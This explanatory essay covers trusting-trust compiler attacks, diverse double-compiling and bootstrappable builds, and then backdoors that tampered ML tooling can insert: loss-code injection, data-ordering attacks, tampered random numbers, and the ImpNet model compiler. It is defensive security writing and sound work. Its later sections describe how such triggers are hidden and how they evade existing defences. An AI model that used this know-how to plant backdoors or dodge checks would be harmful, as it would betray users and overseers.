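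When GNU Clisp, an existing Lisp system, was the trusted compiler, stage2 was identical to the honest compiler and different from the malicious one. A diff showed about 270 extra lines in the malicious compiler, including the text of the login program and copies of the compiler's own source code, which it needed to reproduce itself. Wheeler calls this an immediate tip-off, because no compiler should be looking for a login program.

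Wheeler's experiment with Goerigk's compilers was the only one in which he tested DDC on an actual attack. The cause of the mismatch was easy to find because these compilers are tiny and produce readable instructions for a simulated machine. With a large C compiler, the mismatch would be just as obvious, but finding its cause could take much longer.

### GCC: a library that nobody had rebuilt

To show that DDC also works on a large compiler, Wheeler applied it to the C compiler in GCC. He and a colleague, Aaron Hatcher, first tried to check the copy of GCC that came with Fedora, a version of Linux. They failed, even with help from an engineer at Red Hat, the company behind Fedora, because the Fedora project hadn't recorded enough detail about how it built that copy. So Wheeler built a new copy of GCC and tested that instead. His experiment shows that DDC is feasible for a compiler of this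 size, but it doesn't show whether the copies of GCC that people were using at the time had been tampered with.

Wheeler chose Intel's C++ compiler, which also compiles C, as the trusted compiler. It was proprietary and came from a different organisation, so it was unlikely to share much code with GCC. It could not easily compile several newer versions of GCC, and Wheeler settled on version 3.0.4.

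Some of the obstacles were minor. GCC's build process stored the name of the working directory in the executable, so both builds had to use the same name. The build process also relied on an outdated form of a standard Unix command.

The files still didn't match, and finding the reason took a long time. The build process had copied one library, libiberty, from the first stage into the second without recompiling it, although GCC's documentation described a full build as recompiling everything at each stage. The finished compiler was a mixture of code from two different compilers. When Wheeler forced the build to recompile the library, all seven files of the compiler matched bit for bit, including the main one of more than 6 million bytes.

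Wheeler left the assembler, linker, standard C library and operating system out of the test. A tester can include them by treating them as part of the compiler, though this takes more work. The omission looks more serious now that *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026) has demonstrated a self-reproducing attack in strip, a tool that modifies executables after compilation.

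Except with the malicious Lisp compiler, every mismatch in these experiments had an innocent cause. When someone applies DDC to a new compiler, the first mismatches will probably come from bugs and missing build details. This is a weakness, because a tester who has found innocent causes for several mismatches may be too quick to dismiss one caused by a real attack.

### GNU Mes on three Linux distributions

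Wheeler carried out all of these experiments himself. The first public use of DDC by anyone else that he knows of was in 2019 and involved GNU Mes, which is meant to be a safe starting point for building a whole operating system from source code. Such a system needs a bootstrap seed, a small set of ready-made executables from which all its other software is built. A smaller seed means people have to trust less machine code. GNU describes Mes as a Scheme interpreter written in about 5,000 lines of simple C and a C compiler written in Scheme, each of which can build the other.

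Reproducible Builds' *Reproducible bootstrap of Mes C compiler* (2019) describes a diverse double-compiling check done at a meeting in Marrakesh. Developers built Mes on three Linux distributions, GNU Guix, Nix and Debian, using a different major version of GCC on each. They then used each Mes compiler to build Mes again. The three final executables were bit-for-bit identical, and the developers later got the same result with tcc.

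Wheeler calls this an "awesome application of DDC" but thinks it adds only limited confidence. The three distributions are closely related and share many components, including the Linux kernel and the standard C library. The three versions of GCC also have common ancestors. If someone had tampered with one of those ancestors, all three versions could have inherited the same backdoor and passed it on to Mes. The later build with tcc is more valuable because tcc is a different compiler, but Wheeler notes that few details of that build are available.

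### Why not use the trusted compiler for everything?

A tester who has a trustworthy compiler may still need the suspect one, because the trustworthy compiler may be unsuitable for daily work. For DDC it only has to compile one program, so it can be slow, produce slow programs or lack important features. These limitations can even help, since a simple compiler is easier to inspect. Researchers have used a computer to help prove that one C compiler, CompCert, is correct. Wheeler points out that a compiler like this could omit many optimisations and still be used to check a faster one.

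His more important reason is that if everyone switched to the trusted compiler, an attacker would only have to tamper with that one. With DDC, the attacker has to tamper with both compilers in ways that have the same effect. The tester can also choose the trusted compiler after the attack, or write one and keep it secret. One organisation can run the test and publish the hashes, and everyone else can keep using their usual compiler.

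Some developers disagree about whether DDC is still needed when a system has a sufficiently small bootstrap seed. Štikonas (2023), in *Re: diverse double-compilation*, a message to a mailing list about bootstrapping, argues that a compiler built up from a tiny seed is already trustworthy, and so is any second compiler compiled with it, so there is nothing left to check. Another member of the list replied that DDC still makes sense because these builds have various dependencies.

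GNU Guix illustrates the reply. According to GNU Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap*, all its packages go back to a 357-byte program that a person can check by hand. But the build also needs a working computer, an operating system and, for its first steps, a ready-made Scheme interpreter of 25 mebibytes, about 70,000 times the size of that program. Štikonas (2023) agreed in a later message that repeating the build in different environments is worthwhile, and accepted that this could be called a form of DDC. So the two sides disagree more about the name than about what to do. A small seed leaves fewer places to hide tampering, and a second build in a different environment can help check the places that remain.

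### Recent work

Several recent projects apply DDC or try to make it easier. Wheeler's website lists a 2023 master's thesis by Niklas Rosencrantz at KTH in Stockholm, which stages a trusting-trust attack to steal bitcoin and uses DDC as the defence. A small project called *trust chain* reports a DDC check of its own compiler from two starting points, GCC and a chain of programs that begins with hand-typed machine code. The project's developers ran this check themselves, so it is a useful example of the method but not an independent audit.

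In *A fully reproducible C toolchain rooted on POSIX shell*, Huberdeau (2026) addresses the problem of finding a sufficiently different trusted compiler. A shell runs typed commands on Unix-like systems, and POSIX is the standard for how it should behave. Huberdeau's C compiler, pnut, can build itself and tcc using only human-readable source files and any shell that follows the standard.

Different people wrote these shells, which include bash, ksh, dash and zsh. A tester could run pnut in each of them and compare the results. To go unnoticed, an attacker would have to tamper with all the shells in the same way, or with something they share, such as the operating system or the compiler that built them. The shells would provide more variety than three versions of GCC, but a tester who ran them all on one Linux machine would still depend on a single kernel.

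## When does diverse double-compiling miss the tampering?

DDC comes with a proof, so a tampered compiler can pass only if one of the proof's assumptions is false. In his dissertation, Wheeler considers how an attacker could make one false. Some of the methods he describes rely on a backdoor in something the tester left out of the test, such as the operating system. In 2026 researchers built a working attack of this kind in a small tool that runs after the compiler.

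### Interfering with the test

An attacker who controls the testing machine can wait for the test to produce stage2 and then replace that file with a copy of the suspect compiler. The two files will match because the tester is comparing the suspect compiler with its own copy. Wheeler therefore advises testers to use an isolated machine, set up from trustworthy installation media, that runs nothing except the test.

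The attacker can also tamper with the operating system that the suspect compiler normally runs on, so that it runs the tampered compiler but supplies a clean copy whenever somebody reads the file to test it. The clean copy correctly passes the test, and developers go on using the tampered original. A tester can get around this by shutting the machine down and reading its disk from another machine, unless the attacker keeps a clean file on the disk and alters the program only when the system loads it into memory. In that case, the tester has to include the operating system in the test. A tampered system could also display a harmless version of malicious source code, so Wheeler recommends reading the source on a separate machine.

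Testers can weaken the comparison by leaving ccache on. Many Linux distributions use this program, which stores the results of earlier compilations to save time. If ccache fails to distinguish the trusted compiler from the suspect, it returns the suspect's old output, and the test is worthless. Wheeler advises turning ccache off.

DDC can also miss tampering if testers accept a near match because some file formats record the build time, which makes even honest builds differ. For people deciding whether to install an ordinary package, Wheeler supports a looser standard that ignores dates and a list of file names considered harmless. The list includes .gitignore, a settings file that no program should run, but he points out that an attacker could put malicious code there if a program were written to run it. For DDC, he prefers to remove the differences, for example by giving both builds the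 same time, because it can be extremely difficult to show that a difference is harmless if an attacker may have chosen it.

### Tampering with both compilers

An attacker can also try to put the same tampering into the trusted compiler. But the tester can choose that compiler late and keep the choice secret, so Wheeler argues that the attacker would have to tamper with every likely candidate in advance. Each one must reproduce its own backdoor when developers rebuild it, and must also recognise the others' source code, since any of them might be used to check any other. With five compilers, there are 25 combinations of compiler and source code, and a new version of any compiler could break some of them.

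In diverse double-compiling, the tester needs only one compiler that the attacker missed. Wheeler points out that this reverses the attacker's usual advantage in computer security, where an attacker needs a single weak point while the defender has to protect everything.

His argument is convincing when the candidates have little in common, but much weaker when they share an ancestor, as the three versions of GCC in the Mes test did. For the same reason, Wheeler advises against using an older version of the suspect compiler as the trusted one.

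### Malicious code that appears in only one version

Wheeler calls another method a "pop-up" attack. Suppose auditors read the source code of version 1 of a compiler and use DDC to confirm that the executable corresponds to it. An attacker then breaks into the project's source code, adds a self-copying backdoor to version 2 and removes it from version 3. If the developers use version 2 to build version 3, the executable of version 3 contains the backdoor but its source code is clean, so anyone who reads only the source code of versions 1 and 3 will not find it.

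Whether DDC detects the backdoor in version 3 depends on which source code the tester uses for the parent. If the tester uses version 2's source, which contains the malicious code, the trusted compiler compiles that code into stage1. Stage1 then puts the backdoor into stage2, so stage2 matches the suspect and DDC misses the backdoor. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the parent's source code describes a compiler that translates accurately.

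The result is different if the developers compiled version 3 a second time with itself, as many projects do. The tester can then use version 3's source code for both steps. Stage1 and stage2 are both clean, so the suspect fails the comparison with stage2.

Wheeler recommends running DDC on every release before anyone uses it as a compiler, or at least at unpredictable intervals. Someone also has to read every change to the source code, because the malicious lines may exist for only one release.

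Even a careful reader may miss harmful code. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers compete to write harmful code that looks innocent. Wheeler's website also describes a 2015 demonstration by Scott Bauer, Pascal Cuoq and John Regehr, who exploited a bug in an untampered compiler. They wrote innocent-looking code for sudo, a program that gives users administrator rights, and the bug turned that code into a backdoor. DDC can't detect this because the bug is in the compiler's source code, so the compiler still corresponds to its source.

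### A backdoor in a tool that trims executables

In *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, presented in October 2026, Julien Malka and colleagues used a tool called strip to infect almost every program in an installer for NixOS, a Linux distribution. Compilers usually leave extra information in executables, such as function names, to help programmers find errors, and strip removes it to make the files smaller. It seems an unlikely place for a trusting-trust attack because it doesn't read or write source code.

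The attacked version of NixOS starts from a bootstrap seed of about twenty ready-made programs, including a C compiler, a shell and strip. It uses these to build new copies of its basic tools from source code, then uses the new copies to build the tools again. The final set no longer refers to the seed. Whenever NixOS builds a package, a clean-up step runs strip on the finished executables.

Malka and colleagues assumed that an attacker could replace one program in the seed but couldn't change any source code or build instructions. For example, the attacker might break into the machine that produces the seed or persuade the maintainers to accept a new seed.

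The tampered strip works normally but also adds a small routine to the executables it processes. The routine runs when the program starts, and then the program continues as usual. When NixOS compiles a new strip from clean source code, the old strip trims the new one and adds the routine to it. The new strip does the same to its successor, and the last copy infects the rest of the distribution.

In the experiment, the routine only printed "You've been pwned!", but it could have done anything the user had permission to do, such as stealing passwords. The researchers built NixOS's graphical installer, and all 1,199 of its packages built successfully. Of the 3,791 programs they could start from the command line, 3,790 printed the message. The exception was Firefox, whose build instructions turn strip off.

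They also ran the distribution's own installer tests, which start a complete virtual machine and imitate a user, for instance by installing NixOS from scratch. No test failed, but these tests check for broken programs, and the infected programs still worked.

The attack avoids two limits of Thompson's. A small edit to the source code could have stopped his backdoor from copying itself, but the tampered strip doesn't read source code. It also infected programs written in other languages, including Rust and Go, whereas a C compiler can infect only programs written in C.

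Malka and colleagues give three conditions that a tool must meet to carry such an attack:

- People trust a ready-made copy of the tool before anyone builds it from source code.
- That copy modifies the next copy of the tool.
- The next copy goes on to do the same job.

Without the first condition, the attacker has no tampered copy to start from; without the second, a rebuild produces a clean tool; and without the third, the tampering stops after one generation. Thompson's attack worked because an ordinary compiler that builds itself meets all three.

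To find other candidates, the researchers examined close to forty tools that the standard NixOS build calls directly. The table shows some of them.

| Tool | What it does in the build | In the seed? | Modifies its successor, which does the same job? |
|---|---|---|---|
| strip | Trims finished executables | Yes | Yes |
| patchelf | Changes where executables look for libraries | Yes | Yes |
| install, cp | Copy finished executables into place | Yes | Depends on how the package installs its files |
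| make | Runs the build commands | Yes | No |
| sed, patch | Edit source text | Yes | No |
| tar, gzip | Handle archives | Yes | No |

The "no" entries may be too generous, because the researchers counted only tools that handle finished executables. A tampered tar could in principle alter source code while unpacking it, including the source code of the next tar. Somebody could find the altered text on the build machine, but few people look there.

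The prototype works on only one common type of processor and does not infect shared libraries, and other distributions may not run strip by default. It is easy to detect because the researchers gave the added code an obvious label and made every infected program identify itself as infected. A real attacker could let the backdoor copy itself quietly from one copy of strip to the next, possibly for years, and activate it only in a chosen target.

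### The same tool on both sides

According to Malka and colleagues, DDC would miss their attack because testers replace the compiler but not strip. In Wheeler's notation, with the clean-up step added, the two files in the comparison are:

cA = strip(compile(sA, cP))

stage2 = strip(compile(sA, stage1))

If the compiler has not been tampered with, the two files are identical before strip processes them. A tampered strip then adds the same backdoor routine to both, so the tester still sees a match.

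Rebuilding the whole package independently has the same weakness. Several Linux distributions try to make their packages bit-for-bit reproducible, so anyone can rebuild one and compare hashes. But if a tool is tampered with, the process "just reproducibly builds a malicious binary", as *Building a Secure Software Supply Chain with GNU Guix* (2022) puts it. Courant, Lepiller and Scherer point out in *Debootstrapping without Archeology* (2022) that people who check a package this way mostly use an identical build environment, supplied by the provider they are trying to check.

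Wheeler warned in his 2009 dissertation that assemblers, linkers and loaders, which handle a program after the compiler does, would be especially easy places for an attacker to put a trigger. He proposed counting such tools as part of the "compiler", which can extend the term to all the software on the machine.

For NixOS, the tester would collect the source code for all the build tools, including strip, and build it on an unrelated system with unrelated tools. The tester would then use the results to build everything again, producing stage2, and compare each stage2 file with the one from NixOS. The tampered seed never runs in this test, so stage2 lacks the routine added to the NixOS files, and the files don't match.

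Malka and colleagues are right about DDC as people have practised it, including Wheeler, who left tools such as strip out of his own test of GCC. But if they mean that the method can't cover strip, I disagree, because a tester can widen the test to include it. Every tool in the wider test then has to build from source code with unfamiliar tools and still come out identical, and the tester has to remember to include all of them. In 2009 Wheeler listed recompiling an entire operating system as future work.

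Two builds can also share a tampered processor. Wheeler treats processor microcode and other software inside hardware like any other software, but chips are much harder to compare. Even untampered chips contain small defects, so comparing them under a microscope may reveal harmless differences. Manufacturers also adjust chip layouts in ways that contracts forbid the designers to see. Checking one chip doesn't show that the next one from the same factory is untampered.

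### Starting from a few hundred bytes

Another approach is to remove the first of the three conditions. If the bootstrap seed contains no compiler and no strip, an attacker can't put a tampered copy of either there. Developers call this a bootstrappable build, in which they start from as little ready-made machine code as possible and build everything else from source.

GNU Guix used to start from about 250 megabytes of ready-made executables, which nobody could realistically inspect. On ordinary PC processors, a 357-byte program called hex0 replaced most of them. It reads a text file of hexadecimal digits, ignores any comments, and writes the bytes that the digits stand for, so the two characters 58 become one byte with the hexadecimal value 58.

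The source code of hex0 is itself a text file of hexadecimal digits, so a person can compare it with the executable byte by byte. Each source file has only one correct translation, so any other program that converts the digits to bytes must produce the same executable. This makes hex0 far easier to check than a normal compiler, which the tester has to compile twice.

From there, GNU Guix builds a series of tools, each slightly more capable than the last. Hex0 builds hex1, and after several more steps the chain reaches M2-Planet, a compiler for a simple version of C. M2-Planet builds Mes, Mes builds tcc, and tcc makes it possible to build an old version of GCC. Newer versions of GCC follow, and eventually more than 22,000 packages.

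Helsing's engineering blog post *Trusting trust* describes an audit of a 256-byte version of hex0. Of these bytes, 84 are headers that Linux needs to load the program, and the other 172 are code. The company made 121 checks and found nothing hidden. It then checked that the next few tools, up to a small C compiler, used only the file and memory functions they needed. It did find minor faults, such as early tools that don't notice when an input file is missing.

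Above that level, people still have to trust source code that they probably haven't read. The chain includes old software because newer versions are harder to build from scratch. Since 2013, for example, building GCC has required a C++ compiler, which usually means an existing copy of GCC.

A full-source bootstrap also forces an attacker to put malicious code where others can see it. In the NixOS forum thread *Bootstrap-files updates amplifiy exploit of any package into exploit of every package*, one contributor argues that this wouldn't make an attack easier to discover, citing the backdoor in the compression tool xz. But nobody could deny the attack once it was discovered.

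*Nixpkgs Stdenv* (2026), a log of the NixOS developers' chat, records that on 28 January they merged a change that replaces the ready-made seed on PC processors with a chain like Guix's. The version that Malka and colleagues attacked still used the old seed. With the new chain, their attacker would have no ready-made strip to replace and would need another method of attack.

In *Nixpkgs Stdenv*, one of the developers lists what the new build still can't produce from source code: the hardware and its firmware, a running Linux kernel, the program that carries out the builds, and the tiny seed. NixOS also still uses ready-made executables to build the compilers for Rust and Go. An independent compiler, mrustc, can build Rust 1.74, but NixOS would then have to build about 20 more versions, one after another, to reach the current one.

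The forum thread *A Full-Source Bootstrap for NixOS* presents a bachelor's thesis project that also builds the package manager, Nix, from source code. Helsing has so far compiled Nix only with an inherited toolchain, and says that a clever enough backdoor in that toolchain could survive. It plans to rebuild Nix with its audited tools and compare the result with the copy it started from.

Courant, Lepiller and Scherer combined a bootstrappable build of the OCaml compiler with a diverse check. They built the compiler from source through a stack of simple implementations, then compared the result with one produced by a different compiler.

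### Starting from a shell

The C toolchain that Huberdeau completed in January 2026 starts from a shell. A shell's executable is far too big to check by hand, so testers have to compare the results from several shells.

His compiler, pnut, comes in two versions, both written in C. The first, pnut-sh, translates C into readable shell scripts. When it translates its own source code, it produces a C compiler as a script that any standard shell can run and a person can read, so there is no compiler executable to trust. The script then makes it possible to build the second version, pnut-exe, which produces ordinary executables. Pnut-exe compiles tcc, which is the starting point for building GCC.

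Hex0 needs a separate seed for each type of processor, while the script is the same everywhere. NLnet, the foundation that funds the project, adds on its page *Pnut* that the chain has fewer steps because it starts at a higher level. A contributor to another NixOS forum thread, *The Design of a Self-Compiling C Transpiler Targeting POSIX Shell*, notes that a build already needs a shell to run its commands.

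The toolchain is still new. In February 2026 Huberdeau was still packaging the steps from the shell to tcc so others could repeat them. Pnut-exe produces code only for PC processors, but NLnet's *Pnut everywhere* describes plans to support ARM and RISC-V.

The shells also need to come from different operating systems, built with different tools. On the infected NixOS installer, bash was one of the programs that printed the message. Any other shell that the distribution had built and trimmed in the usual way would have gone through the same strip program. A tester who ran pnut in four shells from that system could therefore get identical results because all four were infected.

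## What could a tampered machine-learning tool do to a model?

The tampered strip program infected nearly every program in the NixOS installer because nearly every program passed through it. AI models also pass through shared tools, so a tampered tool can harm a model even if the model's training code, data and settings are clean. The harm it can do, and where a reviewer might find a trace, depend on what the tool handles. A training framework can train extra behavior into the model, while a model compiler can add operations to a finished model.

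Researchers worked out most of these attacks between 2020 and 2022, on models far smaller than today's.

### Extra lessons during training

The framework measures the model's errors on each batch of examples with a single number, the loss, and training adjusts the model to lower it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, changed the code that computes the loss. Their version copies some examples, adds a trigger to the copies, gives them the attacker's preferred labels and includes the model's errors on them in the loss. The altered examples exist only in memory, so the dataset on disk is unchanged.

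The attack is called blind because the attacker writes the code in advance and never sees the data, the training run or the finished model. The attacker therefore can't tune the balance between the normal task and the hidden one. During training, the code calculates how each task would move the weights and sets the balance accordingly.

| Normal task | Trigger | Effect of the trigger | Success rate | Accuracy on the normal task, without and with the backdoor |
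|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects | A pattern of nine pixels | The model answers "hen" | 99% | 65.3%, 65.3% |
| Recognising objects, from an already trained model | One pixel | The model answers "hen" | 99% | 69.1%, 68.9% |
| Counting faces in a photo | One pixel | The model identifies which of four people is present | 62% | 87.3%, 86.9% |
| Judging whether a film review is positive | The name "Ed Wood" | The model rates the review as positive | 98% | 91.4%, 91.3% |

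The last backdoor doesn't require the attacker to touch the input at all, since anyone who mentions the director Ed Wood sets it off.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov put their change in source code, and they acknowledge that a careful reader could find it there. If an attacker put the same change in the framework's executable instead, reading the source would not reveal it. Automated tests might also miss it. In the three popular PyTorch projects that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov examined, the tests checked only the loss's shape, not its value.

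The backdoor ends up in the trained weights, where several defences might detect it. One searches for a small change to the input that always produces the same answer. Another checks which part of an image the model relies on. The attack evaded both when the code added another term to the loss, which reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. A third defence limits the influence of unusual examples, but it failed because the tampered loss affects every batch.

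The attack also leaves a trace during training, because the model has to process the extra examples. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose recording the graph of operations from an untampered loss computation, having an expert sign it, and comparing it with the actual graph at every step. They assume that the attacker controls only the loss code. A tampered framework breaks that assumption, because it builds the graph and could show the checker the expected one. Time and memory use measured from outside the framework would be harder to fake, but the attacker can limit the overhead by acting on a fraction of the batches near the end of training.

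The largest model in these experiments had 82 million weights, about 1/85 as many as the smaller Olmo 3. Language models also compute their loss from predicted tokens, so the method should in principle work on them too, but these results don't show how well it would survive their later stages of training.

### The order of the data

A framework normally shuffles the training examples and feeds them to the model in batches. Most reviewers would treat the shuffling as harmless, but the order affects the result. After two batches, the weights are approximately:

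new weights = old weights − η(g₁ + g₂) + η²H₂g₁

Here η is the size of each step, and g₁ and g₂ are the directions in which the two batches push the weights. H₂ describes how the second batch's push changes after the first batch has moved the weights. Swapping the batches leaves the middle term unchanged but turns the last one into η²H₁g₂. The difference is tiny for one pair, but a tampered tool can order thousands of batches so that the differences add up.

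*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) tested these attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. A normally trained model classified 90.5% of the test pictures correctly. When the attacker changed only the order of the batches, accuracy fell to between 78% and 80%. When the attacker regrouped the individual pictures into different batches, accuracy never rose above about 30%, and the model was soon guessing at random. On a set of news articles, reordering whole batches made almost no difference, but regrouping the articles cut accuracy from 91% to below 60% in the worst cases.

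Developers would notice damage on that scale, but a backdoor is harder to spot. Shumailov and colleagues found a way to plant one using only genuine pictures with correct labels. The tool calculates how a batch of poisoned pictures would change the weights, then searches the dataset for clean pictures whose combined effect is similar. It chooses which pictures appear as well as their order, so some may repeat while others never appear.

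With a flag-like pattern as the trigger and full access to the model, the attack got the model to assign the attacker's label to as many as 91% of triggered pictures, though the rate varied by 13 points between target labels. Without access to the model, the rate was 49% to 68%. With a trigger made of white lines, it was only 16% to 34%, where random guessing would give 10%. Ordinary poisoning with altered pictures reached over 99%.

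A reviewer who reads the dataset will find nothing wrong with it. The evidence of tampering is in the sequence of examples the model received, and a log of that sequence is useful only if something other than the tampered tool wrote it. Shumailov and colleagues point out that the attack could also come from the operating system, the disk or the software that manages distributed storage. In a large training run, different people may control each of these.

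Shumailov and colleagues argue that a larger dataset makes the backdoor easier to plant because it offers more pictures to choose from. But their attack on accuracy may be harder to use against large language models. It ranks the examples during the first pass through the data and lowers accuracy in later passes, while large language models are trained on most of their data only once.

### Tampered random numbers

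A framework also supplies random numbers, for example to set a model's initial weights. These usually come from a pseudorandom number generator, a formula that turns a starting value called the seed into a long sequence that looks random.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that tampering with these numbers alone can be enough to plant a backdoor. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. For a fee, the company could later tell customers how to guarantee approval with a small change to their applications, such as a different last digit in the amount.

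The proof concerns a simple kind of model called random Fourier features. It computes:

answer = sign of the sum of wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

For an input x, gᵢ·x means multiplying each value in x by a random weight and adding up the results. Training sets only the outer weights wᵢ, so the random weights gᵢ keep their initial values, which should follow a bell curve.

A tampered generator produces values of gᵢ that also look like draws from a bell curve, but for a secret key k, every gᵢ·k is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to the input therefore shifts the angle of each cosine by about half a turn, plus whole turns that have no effect, and this reverses the cosine's sign. The sum then changes sign too, so a rejected loan becomes an approved one.

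The word "undetectable" has a precise meaning here and depends on unproved assumptions. Goldwasser and colleagues describe three backdoors with different guarantees.

| Backdoor | What the tester may examine | Assumption | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A check for a secret digital signature, added to any classifier | Only the model's answers | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse | Someone who examines the model's structure may see the check |
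| Tampered random numbers in random Fourier features | The weights, the training data and the random numbers | Certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve | One triggered input, next to its original, reveals the key; nobody has shown that the backdoor survives further training |
| Tampered random numbers in a network with one hidden layer of another common type | The same | Finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network is hard | Nobody has shown that the backdoor survives further training |

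In each case, the guarantee applies to testers with a realistic amount of computing time. A tester with unlimited time could find the backdoor.

The results don't show that anyone can hide such a backdoor in a large language model by tampering with its initial weights. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoor could survive training, which changes those weights. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) addresses the broader question they left open, whether a backdoor in a general model can stay hidden from someone who has the weights.

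Regenerating the random numbers might reveal tampering that no statistical test can find. If the seed and the formula are public, an honest generator can produce the correct sequence, and the tampered numbers won't match it. For customers who pay someone else to train a model, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers, or that several servers generate them jointly, in which case one honest server is enough. A proof that the trainer ran the right program on the right data isn't sufficient unless it also covers the random numbers.

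In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) tested whether the attack needs special cryptographic software by building it with two standard Python libraries. The tampered model was as accurate as a clean one, at about 69%, and after an adjustment the key reversed over 99% of its answers. A random fake key reversed about half, no better than chance.

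Six statistical tests found no difference between the tampered model and a clean one, but this is weak evidence that the backdoor is undetectable. One of the tests can reveal a hidden direction in which the weights vary unusually, but Goldwasser and colleagues had already explained why tests of that kind should miss this backdoor. The six tests also found no difference between two clean models with different random weights, so they may not be very sensitive. Collins and colleagues say they didn't test the lattice assumption and chose their model sizes for convenience. The experiment does show that someone with ordinary programming skills can build the backdoor.

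Tampered random numbers can also make a safety test give the wrong result. In randomised smoothing, a tester adds random noise to an input many times, checks how often the model gives the same answer, and uses this to calculate how far an attacker could alter the input without changing the answer. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, altered the noise slightly and made the calculated robustness wrong by a factor of up to 81. The randomness tests suggested by NIST, the US standards institute, didn't detect the altered generator. One remedy that Goldwasser and colleagues propose for backdoors is to add noise to every input, but this may also fail if the noise comes from the same tampered framework.

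Recent work has extended the idea to language models in use. Some companies watermark generated text by using a secret pseudorandom pattern to influence the choice of words, so that a detector can later recognise the text. *Blind PRNG Hijacking* (2026) describes an attack on such watermarks through the seed of the random-number generator, and notes that attacks on random-number generation have received much less attention than those on data, weights and software packages. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (2026) presents a defence called RNGGuard, which enforces rules about where a framework gets its random numbers, and tests it on PyTorch.

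### ImpNet: a compiler that adds a backdoor

A model compiler works on a finished model, so a backdoor that it adds does not appear even in the checkpoint. Clifford and colleagues demonstrated this with ImpNet, a modified version of TVM, which many companies use to compile models.

The modified compiler adds a few operations to the model's graph that output 1 if the input contains a trigger and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by this number selects either the attacker's answer or the model's real one. The added operations don't use the model's weights, so retraining the model doesn't help if the developer then compiles it with the same compiler.

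The trigger is a pattern of repetition. In text, the backdoor switches on when a word such as "and" recurs at exactly the distances the attacker chose. In one example, a model that detects harmful content flags a passage about blowing up buses and train stations, but classifies a similar passage as harmless when "and" appears at those distances. The same compiled model also reacts to invisible characters at the same distances, so an attacker can add the trigger to any existing text.

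For images, the trigger is a square of 10 by 10 pixels. The attacker's pattern determines whether each of the three colour values in each pixel must equal a reference value or differ from it. A difference of one brightness step is enough, so people can't see the trigger. The model classifies a photo of a cat as a lion when the trigger is hidden in the cat's paw.

Clifford and colleagues measure how hard a trigger is to guess by its entropy, the number of yes-or-no questions a guesser would have to get right. The image trigger has 10 × 10 × 3 = 300 bits. The text trigger in their example has just over 22 bits, because it has seven "and"s with up to nine possible distances for each, which makes 9⁷, or about 4.8 million, combinations.

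ImpNet worked every time the trigger was present and otherwise had no effect on the model's accuracy. The text trigger didn't occur anywhere in Wikipedia.

#### Why testing the answers doesn't find it

A tester who sees only a model's inputs and outputs has to find the trigger by chance or from hints in the outputs. A 300-bit trigger could be any of about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns, so random tests would almost certainly miss it. An image that satisfies 299 of the 300 conditions gets the same answer as it would from a clean model, so the tester can't tell that it was close. Defences that reconstruct a trigger by gradually improving a guess therefore can't tell whether a change has brought them closer.

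The argument is weaker for the text trigger. Someone who knew the type of trigger and could test 1,000 texts per second would need about 80 minutes to try all 4.8 million combinations (about 22 bits). Clifford and colleagues say only that 22 bits would deter a casual defender. An attacker could use a longer pattern, but it would be harder to fit into natural text.

An attacker could also use the signature check that Goldwasser and colleagues describe. A tester who read the compiled code and understood the check would know there was a backdoor but still couldn't produce an input that triggered it.

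#### What the compiled code reveals

The tampering leaves a trace in the machine code. Clifford and colleagues compiled an infected version of BERT, an early language model, and examined it with Ghidra, a program that turns machine code into something closer to source code. The overall structure was unchanged, but about 600 of the 12,000 lines in one function were extra. The whole model came to tens of thousands of lines. The extra lines called three functions whose names gave clues to what they did, but an attacker who distributes a model already compiled can remove such names, and 114 other functions in the file had no meaningful name anyway.

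They conclude that a reviewer could find the backdoor only by knowing exactly what to look for. They did not compare the file with one from a compiler known to be clean, which would have made its 600 extra lines stand out.

#### Defences

Clifford and colleagues consider a long list of defences, most of which look in the wrong place.

| Defence | How it fares against ImpNet |
|---|---|
| Filtering the training data, or limiting the influence of odd examples | Fails, because the data are clean |
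| Inspecting or repairing the weights | Fails, because the compiler doesn't change them |
| Watching the output of each layer for unusual values | A careful attacker could scramble these values so that the input merely looks unfamiliar |
| Making harmless changes to the model and checking that its behaviour stays the same | Fails, because the behaviour stays the same with or without the backdoor |
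| Compressing images or adding noise before the model sees them | Could disable this version, but a more robust trigger might survive |
| Running the model twice, with and without noise, and comparing the answers | Could expose this version, at twice the cost |
| Compiling each layer separately | Might stop it, unless the backdoor copies the trigger into each layer's output |
| Reading the compiler's source code line by line | Works only if the tampering is in the source code |

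The last defence fails if the user downloads a tampered executable of the compiler, or a model that somebody else compiled. It can help if the attacker openly contributes a malicious extension to the compiler project, for example one that supports a new kind of chip. But automated code checkers look for typical programming errors, which ImpNet's code doesn't contain, so a person would have to notice that the extra operations serve no purpose.

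Clifford and colleagues advise against using a different compiler for each layer of a model. The approach resembles diverse double-compiling, but nobody compares the compilers' results. A single tampered compiler at the first layer could be enough to compromise the model, so each additional compiler is another one an attacker could exploit.

Their experiments used image classifiers and BERT but no model that generates text, although the operations added to such a model would not need to be much more complicated. More recently, Chen and colleagues found that an untampered compiler can activate a backdoor if an attacker has prepared the weights. This is a different problem because the model is already compromised before compilation.

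### Kernel libraries

The concern about kernel libraries rests on argument rather than a demonstrated attack. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey of backdoors in the structure of models, lists tampered versions of standard operations as a possible attack. Its main evidence is a demonstration by the security company HiddenLayer, but that demonstration concerns hidden branches in a model's graph and doesn't show what a tampered matrix multiplication could do.

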